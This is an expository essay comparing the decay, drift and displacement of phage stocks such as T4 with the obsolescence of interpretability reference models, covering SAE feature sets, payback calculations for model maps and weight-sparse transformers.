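A shared object can decay until nobody can use it. Its copies can also drift apart, so that two laboratories study slightly different things under one name. Or it can be displaced, losing relevance because the systems a field wants to understand have changed. People tend to call all three obsolescence, but they need different remedies. Freezing a sample, for example, slows decay but doesn't prevent displacement. Phages decay and drift, while model weights hardly do either. But phages are less prone to displacement, which is by far the bigger problem for interpretability.

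### Decay and drift in phage stocks

In 1972 Robert Hancock and his colleagues in Adelaide sealed purified T phages in glass ampoules with a little chloroform and put them in a cold room at about 4 °C. Each ampoule held 10 millilitres, with 1 to 5 billion infective particles per millilitre. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* describes how Dinesh Subedi and Jeremy Barr opened some of the ampoules 48 years later and counted plaques. T5 was missing from the collection, and they left T1 sealed.

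| Phage | Infective particles per millilitre after 48 years |
|---|---|
| T2 | 3 |
| T4 | 4 |
| T6 | 138,000 |
| T3 | none |
| T7 | none |

They mixed whole ampoules of T3 and T7 with bacteria overnight, in case a few particles had survived, but found none. If the T4 particles died at a steady rate, their number halved about every 20 months. An ampoule would then have gone from tens of billions of particles to about 37, and in another decade it would probably have had none. The number of T6 particles halved only about every three and a half years. The ampoules all came from one box in one laboratory, and nobody has a full record of how it was kept. But because they shared that box and had similar counts on their labels, the difference between phages is probably real.

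A phage worker can easily rescue a dying stock, since a single live particle will produce billions of descendants. But each round of growth gives mutations another chance to appear, so she can't prevent decay without risking genetic change in the stock.

To measure drift, Subedi and Barr compared the DNA of the 1972 T4 with two lines in current use. One, from their own laboratory in Melbourne, originally came from a commercial culture collection. The other came from a laboratory in Washington, D.C., which had received it from A. H. Doermann before 1990. Out of about 169,000 base pairs, they counted 8 differences from the 1972 stock in the Melbourne line and 13 in the Washington line, though their list of individual mutations has one more for each. One difference changes an amino acid in gene A of rII, the region that Benzer mapped. Another, found only in the Washington line, is in the tail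 fibre gene that helps determine which bacteria T4 can infect.

The Washington line has all the differences that the Melbourne line has, plus five of its own. The shared differences could have arisen in an ancestor of both current lines or in the line that led to the Adelaide stock. There is no evidence that the others descend from the 1972 phages. Other T4-like genomes in a public database contain 12 of the 13 variants, so it is plausible that the Adelaide stock is the one that changed.

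The differences had no visible effect. All three lines had a latent period of about 20 minutes, killed bacteria at the same rate, and infected the same 6 of 11 *E. coli* strains. The host mattered far more than the line. An infected cell released an average of about 190 new particles if it was strain B and about 109 if it was K-12. A phage worker in 2020 could therefore still have compared her growth curves with someone else's if they both used the same host.

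The T4 reference sequence in the public database was less reliable than the phages. All three lines differed from it in 172 to 175 places but hardly differed from one another, so most of those differences are probably errors in the reference. Biologists had assembled it from small fragments over two decades and last updated it in 2003. The newer reference sequences for T2 and T6 differed from the 1972 stocks in only 12 and 16 places. Subedi and Barr propose replacing the T4 reference with the sequence of the Adelaide stock.

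The host has drifted too, even before the phage agreement. Strain B goes back to a bacterium from the Institut Pasteur that Félix d'Herelle, one of the discoverers of phages, was using by 1918. It passed through several laboratories before reaching Luria around 1941, and he and Delbrück first called it B in print in 1942. Hershey, who was at the centre of the phage group with them, derived at least three strains from the stock that Luria's had come from, and these have somewhat different characteristics. So not every strain called *E. coli* B descends from the B of Delbrück and Luria.

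Mislabelled stocks are a worse problem than gradual drift, because eight mutations in 169,000 base pairs may not matter for most experiments, while using the wrong phage could affect any of them. In the 1970s, a biologist compared stocks of T3 and T7 from different laboratories and found that some were other strains. The "T7" whose DNA matched T3 is a later example.

### Weights and the software around them

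Anyone can check whether a copy of a model's weights is identical to the original by comparing their checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if even one bit of it does. The GPT-2 small that someone downloads today is the one OpenAI released in 2019. If a disk fails, any surviving copy can replace the lost one. Repeated copying adds no mutations, so researchers can keep weights available without drift.

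Models can still get mixed up. According to Google's April 2026 announcement, *Gemma 4*, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma. Most models also come in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a version tuned for chat. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for the base version of six of its seven models and for the chat version of the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B. Someone who loads the chat version of Qwen3-8B with SAEs made for the base version will get numbers that look reasonable but may be wrong. A biologist with a mislabelled ampoule makes the same mistake, but the person using the model can discover it in seconds.

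The software that runs the weights does age. Libraries change their defaults, drop support for old formats and depend on packages that disappear. Missing packages were a common reason for failure when Bai and colleagues tried to rerun interpretability projects. Two versions of a library may also round numbers differently, which seldom matters for a large effect but can change a ranking of nearly tied heads. A simple precaution is to publish a few expected outputs with the weights. The TransformerLens tutorial incidentally does this by printing GPT-2 small's loss on a sample sentence (3.999). If a new installation gives 4.2, something other than the model has changed. Phage workers used resistant strains for a similar purpose.

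### A target that stayed put and one that moves

T4 was useful because biologists could use it to learn how genes work in general, and that hasn't changed since 1944. Cells still read DNA in groups of three bases, so the experiments of 1961 are as relevant now as they were then. Biologists could spend twenty years on one phage without worrying that the mechanisms they were studying would change.

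Phages can be displaced when the research question changes. Doctors are again interested in using phages to treat infections that resist antibiotics, and for that purpose it matters which disease-causing bacteria a phage can kill. T4 killed all three laboratory strains that Subedi and Barr tried, but only three of the eight disease-causing strains. It is a poor stand-in for a treatment, though it is still good for studying genes.

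GPT-2 small is harder to use as a standard than the T phages, because it stands in for systems that companies replace several times a year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

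This figure exaggerates how fast research goes out of date. Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a new lead, even one within the margin of error, and a new leader may be an earlier model with more training, so its internal mechanisms could be nearly the same. Most of the leaders are also closed models, whose weights outsiders can't examine. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI reports that the best models with public weights have been about four months behind the closed ones on average since January 2026. An outsider who always studied the best open model would be only a few months behind, but she would have to keep changing models.

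Advice to newcomers shows how the usual choice of model has changed. In September 2025 Neel Nanda recommended Qwen3 as a good default family because it comes in many sizes and can run with or without a written chain of reasoning. He still suggested GPT-2 small for practising the basic techniques. This is a sensible split, and it makes GPT-2 small partly a teaching model.

Feature sets arrive well after the models they describe.

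| Model | Released | Feature set | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | Bloom's SAEs, 2024 | about 5 years |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | about a year |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | about 3 months |

The delay for GPT-2 small was so long because nobody was training SAEs on language models in 2019. The other delays matter more, since they shorten the time researchers have to use a model's SAEs before its successor appears. Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 (Willison, 2026), only 15 weeks after Gemma Scope 2. When the Qwen team published its SAEs for Qwen3, both Qwen3.5 and the first Qwen3.6 models were already out. The three-month delay for Qwen3.5 is encouraging, though the team could presumably reuse what it had built for Qwen3.

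### What newer models add and what they keep

Some current models have parts that GPT-2 small lacks, so researchers can't learn about those parts from it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, because a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called "experts". Routing complicates ablation when the baseline is a component's average output. If an expert runs on 5 percent of tokens, its average over all tokens is mostly an average of zeros, so the baseline means something different than it does for an attention head that always runs. The Qwen team made larger dictionaries for its mixture-of-experts models, with up to 64 features for each number in the activation vector, compared with 16 for models without experts.

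Newer models also go through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has the model produce whole answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The usual explanation for induction heads, that copying helps predict the next token, still applies to the first stage of training, but it doesn't cover what happens when later training rewards whole answers.

Many of these models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Each token is chosen partly at random and then becomes input for the next, so the answer depends on a long series of separate computations. The IOI circuit describes only one such computation. A comparable description of how a reasoning model solves a problem would have to cover the text it writes and reads back, as well as the computation inside it at each step. Researchers can't ignore this, because reasoning models account for much of the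 recent progress. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year.

The models are still transformers. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka compares the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 with the largest Gemma 3 and finds them very similar, apart from some refinements for long texts. This Gemma 4 model has 60 layers and activation vectors of 5,376 numbers, so it is five times as deep as GPT-2 small and seven times as wide. Some of the smaller Gemma 4 models differ more from the old design because each layer has its own small table of token vectors, in addition to the usual one at the start.

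Because the design persists, methods carry over from one model to the next. A researcher can patch activations, ablate heads or train an SAE on Gemma 4 much as she would on GPT-2 small. But her maps of the old model don't carry over, because head numbers and feature directions are specific to each model. General findings carry over in part. If the Pythia circuits are a guide, she might know what kinds of heads to look for in a new model, but she would have to find them again.

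### When a map pays for itself

Whether displacement makes a shared map a waste of effort depends on how much the map costs and how long people use it. Suppose that mapping a model takes C researcher-days, and that the map then saves s days in each of n studies a month. The time to break even is

months = C / (s × n)

As an invented example, if the map takes 600 researcher-days to make and saves 5 days in each of 20 studies a month, it saves 100 days a month and needs 6 months of use to save as much time as it took to make. Gemma 4 came out 15 weeks after Gemma Scope 2. If everyone had switched to the new model then, the map would have saved only about 350 days.

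People don't all switch at once, so it is more realistic to let use decline gradually. If the number of studies halves every h months, the most that the map can ever save is

total days saved = s × n × h / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With a halving time of 6 months the limit is 866 days, and the map breaks even after about 10 months. With a halving time of 4 months the limit is 577 days, so the map never pays for itself, however long anyone waits. A small change in how quickly a field moves on can thus decide whether the work was worthwhile.

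By this calculation, T4 stayed in use long enough to justify mapping it. A map that took 600 days of work and helped with only one study a month would still have saved that much work in ten years, and biologists have used the gene numbers from the T4 map for much longer than that.

A good map of a model's internals also delays the model's replacement by giving researchers a reason to keep using it. Gemma Scope did this for Gemma 2 2B, which researchers were still using in 2026, when it was two generations old. The work that went into the map is then useful for longer, but the field may also spend longer on a model that has become less relevant.

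The time saved per study is also hard to estimate. Without a published feature set, a researcher could train her own SAE for GPT-2 small in a few days, but she probably couldn't do the study for a model with 27 billion parameters. Counting the days saved therefore understates the value of a published set to her, and it overstates the value to someone who doesn't need features. By September 2025, Nanda thought the field had spent too much effort on small improvements to SAEs, though he still considered them a useful tool. A feature set can lose its value because researchers lose interest in the method, even while the model is still current.

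Real maps take a lot of storage and computation. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, enough space for some 220 million copies of GPT-2 small. It also trained more than a trillion parameters in total, at least 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has. Most of the data was presumably activations. At two bytes per number, a vector of 5,376 numbers takes up about 11 kilobytes, so 110 petabytes would hold roughly ten trillion of them. The company hasn't said how many researcher-days the work took, so nobody outside can put it into the formula. But the company does the work, and most of the benefit goes to researchers elsewhere.

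### Replacing the set on a schedule

One remedy is to date the set of reference models and decide in advance when to replace them. Suppose a field keeps three models and replaces the oldest each year, so each stays for three years. If the 20 studies a month are split evenly among them, each model's map saves about 33 days a month, or 1,200 days over three years. Even if the map appears nine months after the model joins the set, it saves 900 days, still 50% more than it took to make. Two of the three models would carry over each year, so researchers could test a new method on old and new models together.

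A fixed replacement date lets people plan. A doctoral student who starts on a model in its first year knows that others will still be using it when she finishes. But a model may become irrelevant before that date, as happened to some extent when reasoning models appeared, or a new one may add too little to justify the work of mapping it. A rule based on content could address both problems. For example, the field might admit a new model only if it can do something important that no current reference model can, or if well-established findings fail in it. Somebody would then have to run those tests and decide, which is harder to organize than replacement on a fixed date.

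Whatever the rule for replacing reference models, the old ones should remain available for comparison, as T2 to T7 did alongside the BASEL phages. This is easy with models, because their weights don't decay and most of the old ones are small.

### Small models built for study

Another remedy is to build models that are easier to understand instead of trying to keep up with released ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron is connected to everything in the layer's input. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron had a few connections.

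The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average value over the training texts. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

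The circuit for quotation marks, with 12 parts and 9 connections, is small enough to describe completely. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next.

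Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on another circuit. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In a very long list, the average should become too weak for the model to detect the nesting, and the test confirmed this. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is the best evidence in the paper that sparse models can teach us about dense ones. It isn't conclusive, because dense models could make this mistake for some other reason.

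A model built for study is less likely to be replaced, because it was never meant to represent a particular product. Researchers could keep one for decades, as biologists kept T4, if it revealed mechanisms common to transformers in general. Gao and colleagues hope for this, and propose a series of sparse models with abilities up to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, so that researchers would know which patterns to look for in the most capable systems.

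The main obstacle is computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train GPT-3, so a sparse equivalent might take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, but labels that figure speculative. Training methods have improved since 2020, so a sparse model with GPT-3's ability should take less computation than this range suggests, but it would still be a very large project for a model that nobody would use for anything else. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

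The researchers also spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. At that rate, the 600 researcher-days of the earlier example would cover 600 simple tasks, or fewer hard ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding everything outside a circuit at its average value is an imperfect test of the circuit, and critics have argued that sparse circuits found this way may be easy to read without being faithful to the model.

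To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar change on a second task had a weaker effect. These are early results with four-layer models. If the method works at a larger scale, researchers could build a sparse counterpart of a current model for one narrow subject, such as refusals or deception, without mapping the whole model.

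Other researchers have already begun reusing the sparse models, which OpenAI released along with their circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether a single weight can be explained on its own, using one of OpenAI's models, a sparse and a dense model trained on SimpleStories, and Pythia-70M as an ordinary model for comparison. Many of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. The immediate purpose is to develop methods for reading weights, in the hope that someone will later be able to describe dense models in similarly simple terms. This may not happen, but the work doesn't depend on which chat model is current.

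### Remapping every new model

Displacement would matter much less if researchers could quickly make a new map whenever a new model came out. If automation cut the time needed to make the map in the payback example from 600 days to 60, the map would have saved as much time as it took to make after about 18 days of use. Even a model used for only a few months would then be worth mapping.

Parts of this already work. The Qwen team trained SAEs for seven models with a single procedure, language models can label the features, and algorithms such as ACDC can search for circuits. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, in effect remapping each model 154 times, which nobody would have done by hand.

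Unlike the later maps of T4, new maps of models don't preserve the old names. If the Qwen team trains SAEs on its next model, a paper about feature 6159 will refer only to the old model until somebody matches the features in the two dictionaries, and researchers still have no agreed test for a match. Without one, each generation of models would have its own literature, and few results would build on those from the previous generation.

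So far, researchers have mostly tested automated tools against circuits found by hand in old reference models. A model can therefore remain useful for testing tools after it stops being a good stand-in for current systems. But the circuits found in GPT-2 small describe how it predicts a single token, so testing a tool on them can't show whether it would also work on reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.
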